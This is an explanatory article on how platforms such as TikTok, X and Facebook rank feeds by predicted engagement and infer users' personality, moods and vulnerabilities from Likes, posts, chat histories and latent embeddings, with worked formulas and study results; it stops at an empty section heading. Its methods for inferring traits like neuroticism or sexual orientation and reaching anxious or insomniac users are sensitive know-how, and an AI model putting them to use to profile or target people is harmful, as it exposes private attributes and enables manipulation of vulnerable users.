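# Harms from engagement optimisation that uses psychological profiles of users

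## What engagement optimisation and psychological profiling are

Engagement is how much people use an online product, measured by clicks, viewing time, comments, shares and return visits. Engagement optimisation means choosing content, features or messages because a company predicts, or has measured, that they will increase engagement. Social media feeds work this way, as do many video services, games and online shops. Companies predict what will keep each user there from what they can tell about that person. This information amounts to a psychological profile, a record or prediction of the person's traits, moods or susceptibilities. Critics connect the practice with compulsive use, manipulation and poor mental health, while companies say it helps people find things they enjoy.

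### An evening on TikTok

Suppose someone opens TikTok. The app fills her screen with a single video, which she can watch or swipe past. She watches a clip about anxiety to the end, swipes past a recipe after two seconds and likes a video of a cat. *SILC* (2026), a study of how short videos reach phones, used viewing histories donated by 100 users, who saw an average of 332 videos a day. The median video lasted 23 seconds.

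TikTok's published list of what it records includes the videos a user watched, finished, liked or skipped, the accounts she follows, and her region, language and operating system. Some of these signals count for more than others. TikTok (2023) explained in a post about the feed that finishing a longer video is a strong sign of interest, while being in the same country as the video's creator is a weak one.

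The system gathers a large number of candidate videos and uses these signals to estimate how likely she is to like, share, comment on, skip or finish each one, and how long she will watch it. It then combines the estimates for each video into a ranking score, sorts the videos by score and swaps out any that are too alike. Software that selects and orders items for each user is called a recommender system.

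Watching a video changes the rest of a user's feed, and outsiders have tried to measure by how much. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) carried a Washington Post analysis of nearly 900 American users' histories, which compared the 50 videos before each viewing with the 50 after it. On average, users had to skip 1.3 videos to undo the effect of watching one full video about cats or politics, but 2.2 to undo the effect of one about mental health, so mental health may be a harder topic to remove from a feed. A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the system works. A separate experiment also suggests that topics are hard to get rid of. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran their own TikTok accounts and found that many filled up again with an unwanted topic once the account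 stopped signalling disinterest.

Liking a video may affect a user's recommendations less than she expects. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan et al., 2025) compared the content of videos shown before and after a like, and found that the later videos were no closer to the liked one than the earlier ones were. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi et al., 2024) had concluded that liking and following were the main drivers of personalisation. Both results can be true, because the 2024 paper looked for hashtags shared with anything the user had liked or followed earlier, which can detect slow effects as well as immediate ones. The same paper also found that only 30% to 50% of a user's first thousand videos drew on interests the system had already inferred. The system used the rest to try out something new.

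These findings age quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) re-ran earlier tests and found that many reproduced poorly, but confirmed that longer watching leads to stronger personalisation. Masood and colleagues collected their data before a new joint venture took over TikTok's American service in January 2026 (Duong and Naidu, 2026, *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*).

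### Profiles with and without names

An explicit profile has named entries. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a TikTok privacy policy under which the company infers users' age, gender and interests. In the same clause, TikTok states that it does no profiling with "legal or similarly significant effects". Entries such as "extraversion" or "feels insecure" would also be explicit, and much more intimate.

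An implicit profile is the list of numbers that a ranking model learns about a user. The numbers don't need labels. In TikTok's own example, if two people have both engaged with the same two videos and one of them has also engaged with a third, the system may predict that the other will too. Nobody has to know what the videos are about for this to work. If the videos hold the attention of people who lie awake worrying, the model has captured that susceptibility even though the word "anxious" appears nowhere in its records. A company can therefore truthfully say that it keeps no file on its users' mental states while running a feed that responds to those states.

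Profiles also differ in how long they stay accurate. Psychologists expect a trait such as extraversion to hold fairly steady over years, while a mood such as loneliness may lift by the next day. Masood and colleagues sorted videos into 100 groups by content and found that about half of a user's viewing time on any one day went to five groups. By the next day, about four of those five had changed. Over six months, the top five groups took only about a fifth of the time. Topics are not moods, and some of the turnover probably comes from the system's own experiments. Still, a feed can follow such short-lived interests using recent behaviour, with little need for a personality score. Recent behaviour also carries traces of both the user's current mood and their lasting character.

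### Why attention earns money

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the essay at length. Simon was writing about organisations, and he concluded that a good information system should reduce the time a manager has to give it.

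A platform that is free to use and sells advertising has more to sell the longer its users stay. *The Harmful Nature of the Attention Economy* (Ilczuk, 2026) describes users as exchanging their attention for the service, and platforms as reselling that attention to advertisers. The term "attention economy" now usually refers to this business model. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report on recommender systems, adds that longer use produces more data, which improves ad targeting and so makes each further minute of use worth more. It also reports that TikTok's recommender systems have two key metrics, retention and time spent.

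Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for July to September 2026 (Meta, 2026). With the previous quarter's results, it listed its ability to "retain or increase users and engagement levels" and its reliance on advertising revenue among the risks to its business (Meta, 2026). In the third quarter of 2025, improved AI recommendations helped to raise time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads, Meta's text-based network, by 10%, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*.

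Platforms still have reason to care what users think of them, because a feed that bores or repels people loses them. Moehring and colleagues note that platforms break up repetitive runs of content partly because monotony can drive people away in the long run, even when it keeps them engaged in the short term. But they also observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use. Advertising revenue does not depend on whether users are later glad they spent the time.

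### Four things that people run together

A person can use a product a lot, use it compulsively, be a target of manipulation through it, or become unwell because of it. Any one of these can happen without the others, and evidence that establishes one is often weak evidence for the rest.

Heavy use is the easiest to show because logs record it. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) summarises a Washington Post study of 800 American TikTok users. Over five months, light users' daily use rose from 32 minutes to 71, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. The figures don't show whether people wanted to spend that time on TikTok, and without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the rise the feed caused.

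Compulsive use is use that a person repeatedly fails to limit despite wanting to, or despite harm. It is not the same as a clinical diagnosis of addiction. To detect it, a researcher needs to know what the person intended as well as what they did, for example whether they set a limit and broke it, or would pay to have someone enforce one. Patterns of use can suggest it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) faulted TikTok for disregarding two such indicators, the time that minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. These findings are preliminary, and both measures are proxies, since someone who works nights may open TikTok at three in the morning by choice.

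Manipulation is influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, usually without their noticing. It can take seconds, so viewing time is almost useless as evidence of it. For example, a company could manipulate a sleepless user within five minutes of her opening the app by selling her a worthless remedy at one in the morning because its model detected that she was worried. Evidence of manipulation has to concern what the company knew or predicted, how it chose the message or the moment, and whether the message would have worked on the user in a calmer state.

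Individual stories differ on how social media affects health. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article describes Kailey Stephen-Lane, who had to stop using TikTok for a time because its videos were worsening her obsessive compulsive disorder. It also describes Amy Russell, whose feed led her to a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and to treatment that improved her life, but who then could not get the ADHD videos to go away. A single score for "the effect of social media" would hide that Russell gained a health benefit but lost control over her feed. Ilczuk makes a similar point about research that treats platforms as uniform, comparing it to asking whether a lake is harmful when people swim, sail, fish and sunbathe there.

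### Reading the evidence

Most research on social media and well-being reports correlations, meaning that two things tend to rise and fall together. For example, heavier users also report more depression. This could be because use makes people depressed, because depressed people use social media more, or because something else, such as loneliness, leads to both. The Washington Post's figures on skipping have the same weakness. Someone who finishes a video about ADHD may also be searching for the subject that week, and those searches could explain part of what later appears in their feed.

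A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning people to groups by chance. The largest one on staying off social media is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between academics and Meta researchers. The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. It offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because the groups were random, they should have been alike on average in everything else, including loneliness, so a difference between them at the end is evidence that the extra five weeks away had an effect. When the team applied standard correlational methods to the same data, the results were wrong in unpredictable directions.

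Allcott and colleagues asked people how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, and combined the answers into one index. Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. On a bell curve, an improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. Business Today's *Switch off, feel better* (2026) reports that the researchers equate this with about 3.8% more people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one large review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

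The Instagram figure is the less certain of the two, because it was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for testing 61 outcomes. A small average can also hide a larger effect on some people. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 from leaving Instagram, but the team had not planned that comparison in advance, and checking enough subgroups will turn up some large effects by chance.

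The experiment randomly assigned people to spend time away from an entire platform, including friends' photographs and political news. People who stayed off Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and those who stayed off Instagram spent all of it that way. The result is therefore evidence about social media use in general and doesn't isolate the effect of profiling. To do that, researchers would have to keep everyone on the same app and randomly assign whose feeds draw on a profile. Platforms are well placed to run such tests. Moehring and colleagues want them to exempt a group of users from design changes for a year or more, compare that group with everyone else, and publish what they find.

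## How a psychological profile is inferred from behaviour

People with similar characters tend to like, watch and write similar things, so behaviour gives clues about character. To build an explicit profile, researchers usually start with volunteers who answer a questionnaire about themselves and share their online records. The researchers look for patterns that link the records to the answers, then use those patterns to predict from other people's records how they would have answered.

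### The five traits

Most of this research uses the Big Five, which describes personality with five traits. Openness is an interest in ideas, art and imagination. Conscientiousness covers order, self-discipline and a sense of duty. Extraversion covers warmth, assertiveness and a taste for company and excitement. Agreeableness covers trust, modesty and concern for others. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood, and some researchers report its opposite, emotional stability. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* also lists impulsiveness and vulnerability under neuroticism, which makes it an especially worrying trait for a company to predict.

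Each trait is measured on a scale, and most people fall near the middle. People answer a questionnaire about how well certain statements describe them, and their answers are combined into a score for each trait.

### From Likes to traits

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who used a Facebook application called myPersonality. The application gave the researchers each volunteer's Likes, which are marks of approval for things such as bands, brands, films and slogans. It also gave them test results, including Big Five scores for 54,373 people from a 20-question questionnaire.

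The researchers first made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things that people had liked. A cell contained 1 if the person had liked the thing and 0 if not. The average person had liked 170 things, so more than 99% of the cells were 0.

Such a sparse table is hard to learn from, because two people with similar tastes may not share a single Like. The researchers therefore compressed it into 100 columns, called components, using singular value decomposition, which merges columns that tend to be filled in by the same people. Two heavy metal fans who had liked different bands would now look alike, because both would score high on any component in which metal bands weighed heavily.

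Next, the researchers used regression to find the weights that best turned a person's 100 numbers into their questionnaire score:

predicted score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Here C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the person's values on the components, β₁ to β₁₀₀ are the weights, and α is a constant. To check that the weights worked on new people, the researchers fitted them to nine tenths of the volunteers, predicted the scores of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone. Anyone with the weights could then use them to predict the score of a person who had never seen the questionnaire.

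The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they line up perfectly. The correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.3 for the other three traits. For satisfaction with life, it was only 0.17. The researchers suggested that people's answers to the life satisfaction questionnaire partly reflect their mood on the day, whereas Likes build up over a long time.

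For attributes with two categories, the paper's percentages measure how often the model would rank two people correctly if one were picked at random from each category. The model "correctly discriminates" between gay and straight men in 88% of cases, which means it would give the gay man the higher score in 88% of such pairs. It doesn't mean that 88% of the men it picked out as gay would be gay. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, based on what they had entered in their Facebook profiles, so a list of the highest-scoring men could still include many straight ones.

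Few of the useful clues had an obvious connection to the trait they predicted. Liking the page for curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users whose profiles marked them as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied on weaker but more common signals, such as liking Britney Spears. Avoiding the pages that would obviously reveal an attribute is therefore not enough to keep it private.

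### Comparing the computer with friends

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used a larger sample of 86,220 volunteers and a longer questionnaire of 100 questions. It again predicted traits from Likes, using a form of regression that discards Likes that add little to the prediction. Participants' Facebook friends also filled in a questionnaire about them. The computer's judgments correlated with participants' own scores at 0.56, and the friends' judgments at 0.49. The longer questionnaire probably explains part of the improvement on the 2013 results, because scores from more questions contain less random error.

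The comparison somewhat favoured the computer, because the researchers had fitted the model to people's descriptions of themselves and also used self-descriptions to judge accuracy. The friends had no such training and may have noticed things that people do not admit. But the computer's judgments also predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' judgments did. The Likes may have contributed directly to these predictions, since liking a politician's page reveals a person's politics as well as something about their personality.

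### What a correlation of 0.4 is worth

If a model's predictions of neuroticism correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.4, which is near the top of the range for most of these studies, they account for 16% of the variation in those scores, because that share is the square of the correlation. *Toward Psychoinformatics* calculates the same figure for the 2013 results. With a correlation of 0.4, the typical error is only about 8% smaller than it would be if the model predicted the average score for everyone.

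If predicted scores and questionnaire scores both follow a bell curve, about 27 of the 100 people with the highest predicted scores in a group of 1,000 will also be in the top tenth on the questionnaire. Picking 100 people at random would find 10. About 23 of the other 73 will be less neurotic than the average person. A doctor or employer who assumed that any one of the 100 was in the top tenth would be wrong nearly three times in four.

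Mistakes matter less to an advertiser, because each one wastes only an advert. On a platform with 10 million users, the predicted top tenth contains a million people, of whom about 267,000 are actually in the top tenth. A million people chosen at random would include about 100,000. The predicted group also scores 0.7 standard deviations above the average user. This list is therefore more valuable than a random one to an advertiser whose product appeals to anxious people. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that insurance adverts could emphasise security when shown to neurotic users, and other researchers have since tested whether matching messages to personality makes them more persuasive.

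### Language models as judges of personality

The method used on Likes needs questionnaire answers from thousands of people. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't need these answers because they have already learned from huge amounts of text how people with different personalities write. A researcher can give a model someone's posts and ask it to rate the writer's personality.

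*Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) found that this approach reached an average correlation of 0.29 on Facebook updates, similar to models trained specifically for the task. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave two years of posts from 1,214 Italian Facebook users to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o and averaged the models' ratings. The table compares the results with those from Likes and with those from Azucar and colleagues' meta-analysis of many studies of online records, which is summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*.

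| Trait | Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | Various online records (Azucar and colleagues) | Posts read by language models (Marengo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | about 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | about 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | about 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The meta-analysis found no reliable differences between the traits, so their order in the table means little. The language models did somewhat worse than the older methods, but they needed no training on questionnaires, so anyone with a collection of posts could have used them. Both models are now well out of date.

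Richer text gives better results. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models rate people's personalities from daily video diaries or recordings of whatever was on their minds. The ratings agreed with people's own scores at least as well as friends' and relatives' ratings typically do. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study included just over 160 people and did not collect ratings from their friends or family, so the comparison relies on figures from other research.

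The highest correlations come from models that researchers have trained further on the task. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used interview transcripts from 518 people in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. Asking a model to rate the speakers without further training worked poorly. After training on 80% of the transcripts, a model reached correlations of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness on the rest. These figures may overstate how well the method works. The transcripts came from five projects, including one with firefighters and another with people who had multiple sclerosis, and the interviewers asked each group different questions. If the groups differed in their average traits, a model could have scored well partly by recognising which group a speaker belonged to.

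Chatbot conversations are another source of text. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) describes models trained on 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people to sort users into three groups on each trait. The best accuracy was 61%, and longer histories improved the predictions, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). For extraversion, the most revealing conversations included those about relationships, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline. The researchers considered the risk small for any one person but major at large scale, consistent with the arithmetic above. Some chatbots already keep notes on their users, so the companies that run them would not need to collect the text separately. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and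 Hoque, 2026) found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of its memory entries without being asked.

### Moods and mental health

Moods are harder to predict than traits. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had 108 adults record a diary of about a minute each day and rate their own symptoms. Language models then scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological problem. The models' scores correlated with the self-ratings at an average of 0.42 for differences between people, but only 0.28 for day-to-day changes within one person. Anxiety and low mood were the easiest to detect, at 0.61 between people and 0.43 from day to day. However, the researchers had asked participants to describe how they felt, and most of what people do online contains nothing so direct.

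Ordinary private messages were much less informative. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026), 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour donated their Instagram messages, and researchers used ten language models to predict their answers to eight questionnaires. With the best method, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.38 for how often the adolescents communicated online about mental health, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. It was close to zero or negative for the other five questionnaires, which included ones on sleep disturbance and support from friends.

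Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to what messages can show. A kind message is evidence that a friend offered support, but the person who received it may not have felt supported. Messages sent at two in the morning show that someone was awake, but not that social media was the reason. For several questionnaires, the models also gave nearly everyone similar scores. A prediction near the average is often not far wrong, but it does little to identify who is struggling more than others.

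*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the conversations of 766 people with their scores on a depression questionnaire. People with at least moderate symptoms held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for everyone else, and talked about loneliness more often. Despite these clear differences between the groups, the best model was poor at predicting which individuals had symptoms. Of the people it flagged as having at least moderate symptoms, 34% had them, compared with 25% of the whole sample, and it missed about half of the people who had them. The researchers concluded that the model was too weak for screening. They also noted that people may chat late at night for reasons other than insomnia, such as shift work or caring for a relative.

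### Where explicit profiles go wrong

A model learns from volunteers, who may not resemble the people it is later used on. Kosinski and colleagues' volunteers were about 26 on average. Nearly three quarters of Marengo and colleagues' sample were women, and a similar share were aged 18 to 25. Peters and Matz found that language models judged several traits more accurately in women and younger people, but could not tell whether this came from the models' training text or from differences in how people express themselves online.

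Behaviour and what it reveals about people also change over time. Liking *The Colbert Report* was a good predictor of intelligence in 2013, but the programme ended the following year. As culture changes, models have to be refitted using new questionnaires. Marengo and colleagues compared the traits inferred from people's posts in one year with those inferred from the next, and the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.60. Traits are supposed to be more stable than that, so much of the difference probably came from a lack of data, as people posted an average of only 35 times in the second year.

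Independent researchers have lost much of their access to data. Facebook Likes were public by default in 2013, and in 2018 Marengo and colleagues collected posts through a Facebook interface that was then still open to such research. Several newer studies depend on people downloading their own records and donating them, which many decline to do. Of the 237 adolescents in the survey that Ding and colleagues used, 103 donated their Instagram messages. The platforms still have the complete records, and could probably make better predictions than those in any published study.

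Finally, the questionnaires measure personality imperfectly. Marengo and colleagues used one with only two questions per trait. In the 2013 study, people who answered the openness questions twice got scores that correlated at just 0.50. If half the variation in the scores is random error, even a perfect prediction of someone's underlying openness would correlate with the questionnaire at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. The reported correlation of 0.43 would then correspond to about 0.61 with the trait itself, so the low correlations understate how well Likes predict personality. This correction doesn't account for people who consistently flatter themselves, because it deals only with random error.

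### Profiles without labels

A recommender system can avoid many of these problems because it doesn't need a questionnaire. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) describes a common design in which the system learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item. To predict how much a user will want an item, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

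Suppose each list has only two numbers. A user's list is (0.2, 0.9), a video of rain sounds has (0.1, 0.8) and a football clip has (0.9, 0.1). The prediction for the rain video is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, and for the football clip it is 0.27, so the rain video ranks higher. The system found these numbers by adjusting them until the predictions matched what people had watched.

If many people who can't sleep watch rain sounds, breathing exercises and videos about worry, their second numbers will all end up high. If someone then uploads an advert for a useless sleep remedy and a few of these people watch it to the end, the advert's own second number rises, and the system starts showing it to other users with high second numbers. The advert now has an audience of insomniacs, although an engineer looking at their records would see only decimals. In the same way, the system could group dieters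 who finish every video about counting calories, or lonely people who spend their evenings watching strangers chat to the camera.

Research supports parts of this account. *RAID* (2025), a paper about protecting recommender systems, considers an attacker who has obtained users' lists of numbers and knows a private attribute, such as gender, for some of those users. The attacker can train a simple model to predict the attribute for everyone else, and the paper cites earlier work in which this succeeded. The lists must therefore contain information about the attribute, even if no one put it there on purpose. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) likewise notes that designers may unintentionally bring inferred sensitive attributes into a system. Dimensions without familiar names can also be informative. *Latent human traits in the language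 of social media* (Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues, 2018) derived a set of traits purely from how people wrote on Facebook and found that it sometimes generalised better than the Big Five.

None of these papers tested whether the feeds of TikTok or Instagram identify insomniacs, and it would be hard to find out without the companies' own data. Such a system could hold people's attention well even if it were poor at diagnosis, because it learns from whether users keep watching, not from their reasons for watching. A nurse on a night shift who watches the same videos as an insomniac would have similar viewing data and would see the same advert.

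## How ranking systems learn what holds each user

An implicit profile affects a user only when a recommender system uses it to decide what she sees next. Like TikTok, large platforms generally predict how each user will react to items and rank the items by the resulting scores. They then record how users actually react and retrain their models on these records, so the predictions keep improving.

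### One turn of the loop

Large platforms have too many items to examine every one for every user. According to Moehring and colleagues, platforms first remove items that break their rules, then use a quick, rough search to narrow what may be billions of items to a set of candidates. X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes two sources of candidates in the documentation for its "For You" feed. One holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches everyone else's posts by comparing a list of numbers for the user with a list for each post, much as in the rain sounds example.

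JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026. It found that the system gathers a few thousand posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares for posts that fail a later check on whether X should show them.

The ranking model estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or click on each candidate post, and how likely she is to mute, block or report its author. It uses her recent actions and a longer-lasting list of numbers it has learned about her.

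X then adjusts the order by reducing the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. Without a rule like this, posts from one prolific author the user likes could fill the screen.

The user then watches, comments or scrolls past. If the model gave her a 4% chance of commenting on a clip about parking fines and she did comment, retraining will tend to raise its predictions for similar clips, for her and for people who behave like her. Scrolling past has the opposite effect. The records contain no reactions to items the system never showed her.

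Companies build their ranking systems around clicks and comments, even though they also care about advertising revenue and whether users come back. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A platform has no good way to connect the choice of one post with revenue or loyalty months later, but it finds out within seconds whether the user engaged with that post. It therefore uses engagement as a stand-in for these larger goals. How well engagement reflects users' welfare is a separate question.

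### The ranking formula

The usual way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will react to this item in a particular way, and each w is the weight the platform gives that reaction. The weights are usually the same for everyone, while the probabilities depend on the user.

A hypothetical platform counts three reactions, with a weight of 1 for finishing a video, 15 for commenting and 30 for sharing. For each of two users, the system has to choose between a cookery tutorial and a provocative clip about people who let their dogs off the lead. The second user rarely comments on or shares anything, even when a clip annoys her.

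| Item and user | Chance of finishing | Chance of commenting | Chance of sharing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial, either user | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.80 |
| Clip, first user | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.30 |
| Clip, second user | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.625 |

For the first user, the clip scores 0.40 × 1 + 0.04 × 15 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.30, so it ranks above the tutorial. For the second, it scores 0.625, so she sees the tutorial first. The two users are equally likely to finish the clip, and each is more likely to finish the tutorial. The system shows the first user the clip first because it predicts from her profile that she will respond to provocation.

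The weights matter as much as the profile. If the platform counted only finishing, the tutorial would rank above the clip for both users, by 0.50 to 0.40. Comments and shares supply 0.90 of the clip's 1.30 points for the first user, even though the chance that she will comment is only 4%.

In X's August code, a report had a weight of −234 and a like 0.5. JOPR points out that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a user will report or like a post, not the number of reports or likes it has already received. People who claimed that one report cancelled 468 likes had misread the weights. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to have any influence. If a user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the prediction takes 0.0234 points off its score. A 5% chance that she will like the post adds 0.025, which slightly more than makes up for it.

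Some systems do not compute an explicit sum at this stage. Moehring and colleagues describe a design in which engineers assign a value to each kind of past behaviour and train a neural network to predict the value of showing an item. The platform still has to decide how much a comment is worth compared with a like, but it does so when it prepares the training data.

### What platforms have chosen to optimise

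Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Misleading and sexualised thumbnails became common, because a thumbnail can attract clicks even if the video disappoints. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected watch time, so a video that someone abandoned after a minute counted for only a minute. In 2023, Narayanan still gave watch time as YouTube's main objective. His account came from outside the company and is more than three years old, so it is only weak evidence of how YouTube weighs watch time against other signals today.

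Facebook instead announced in January 2018 that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would strengthen relationships and improve well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Facebook had a second motive, according to internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

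*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Rachel Metz, CNN, 2021) describes how Facebook chose the weights for different kinds of feedback. In little more than a month, staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds they found meaningful, and used experiments to estimate which kinds led people to post more. Respondents said that who interacted with them mattered more than the kind of interaction. Staff then multiplied the points for each interaction by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

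X published its ranking weights in August 2026, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main ones. The table shows them beside Facebook's. Facebook used its points to measure interactions as well as to guide ranking, so the best way to compare the two columns is by how much each company valued one reaction relative to another.

| Reaction | Facebook, early 2018 | X, August 2026 |
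|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.5 |
| Repost without added text | 5 | 1 |
| Comment or reply | 30 if "significant" | 5 |
| Repost with added text | 30 if "significant" | 5 |
| Private message | 30 if "significant" | 5 |
| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Copying the link | not listed | 20 |

In Facebook's ranking, a "significant" comment was worth 30 likes and needed only about five different words. A reply on X was worth 10 likes.

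Facebook's 2018 weights are out of date. By early 2019 its ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits, and the company revised the formula several times in 2020. According to more recent disclosures, summarised by Moehring and colleagues in 2025, Facebook and Instagram predict how likely users are to tap, watch or otherwise respond, and the predictions differ between formats such as posts and stories.

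TikTok's formula became public through a leak. In December 2021 Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, reported on an internal document that named four goals for the system: value to the user, long-term value to the user, value to creators and value to the platform. Carrigan (2021), in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm*, quotes a summary according to which the "ultimate goal" was more daily users. The document gave this formula:

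P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Smith's report did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* suggests that P and E are predictions about the user and V is the value TikTok places on each reaction, which would make the formula the same weighted sum as above. According to Gizmodo, the document described the equation as "highly simplified". FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) reports that Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document, called the method "traditional stuff" and attributed TikTok's advantage to its enormous amount of data and willing audience. The formula is five years old, and TikTok's American service has since changed ownership.

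The most recent evidence comes from X, whose weights keep changing. Peter Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post written after 24 November 2026, used an AI model to read the latest release and found that the weight on a like had risen to 0.708, while the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The like weight had grown by a larger proportion, so one "not interested" now offset about 79 likes instead of 86.

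X also counts how long users look at a post, which they may not think of as a reaction. When the company, then called Twitter, published an earlier formula in 2023, Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that it seemed to ignore viewing time. He approved, because people often can't help looking at things they would never choose to share. JOPR found that the August 2026 code gave 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing. A predicted minute was therefore worth 0.24 points, nearly half as much as a like predicted with certainty.

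Published weights explain only part of a feed, because the probabilities come from a model trained on private data. Gregor Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers X's 2026 code less transparent than it first appears. Outsiders could find explicit references to Elon Musk's posts and to political parties by reading earlier versions of the code, but they can't find a preference that a model has learned from data this way.

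### Showing things to find out who reacts

Recommender systems explore, which means they show some items partly to learn how people react to them. They do this because a system that showed people only what it already predicted they would engage with would never detect their other interests, and new posts would never find an audience.

In X's August code, exploration could lift one post to around the 15th or 16th place in a user's feed if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and the post had fewer than 1,000 views. The code also included a more elaborate method, a multi-armed bandit, which takes account of uncertainty but which X had switched off by default. Suppose 5% of 1,000 viewers liked one post, and one of ten viewers liked another. The second post's true like rate could be 2% or 20%. The bandit randomly draws a plausible rate for each post and shows the post with the higher draw,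 so the second post gets shown regularly until the system has enough data to estimate its rate better.

Systems also try out content on users to explore their interests, as Vombatkere and colleagues found with TikTok. Most of these trials take only a few seconds of the user's time. But to learn from reactions whether someone is drawn to videos about gambling or extreme dieting, a system must show her such a video or track how she responds to similar ones.

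If a platform shows a clip about extreme dieting to a million people, 98% of them might swipe it away while the other 20,000 finish it and watch the next one. An engineer would see a clip with little general appeal and a small, keen audience, the same pattern as a successful video about model railways. Some of the 20,000 may be recovering from eating disorders, and the system has now learned that such videos hold their attention.

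### Tests that keep whatever raises use

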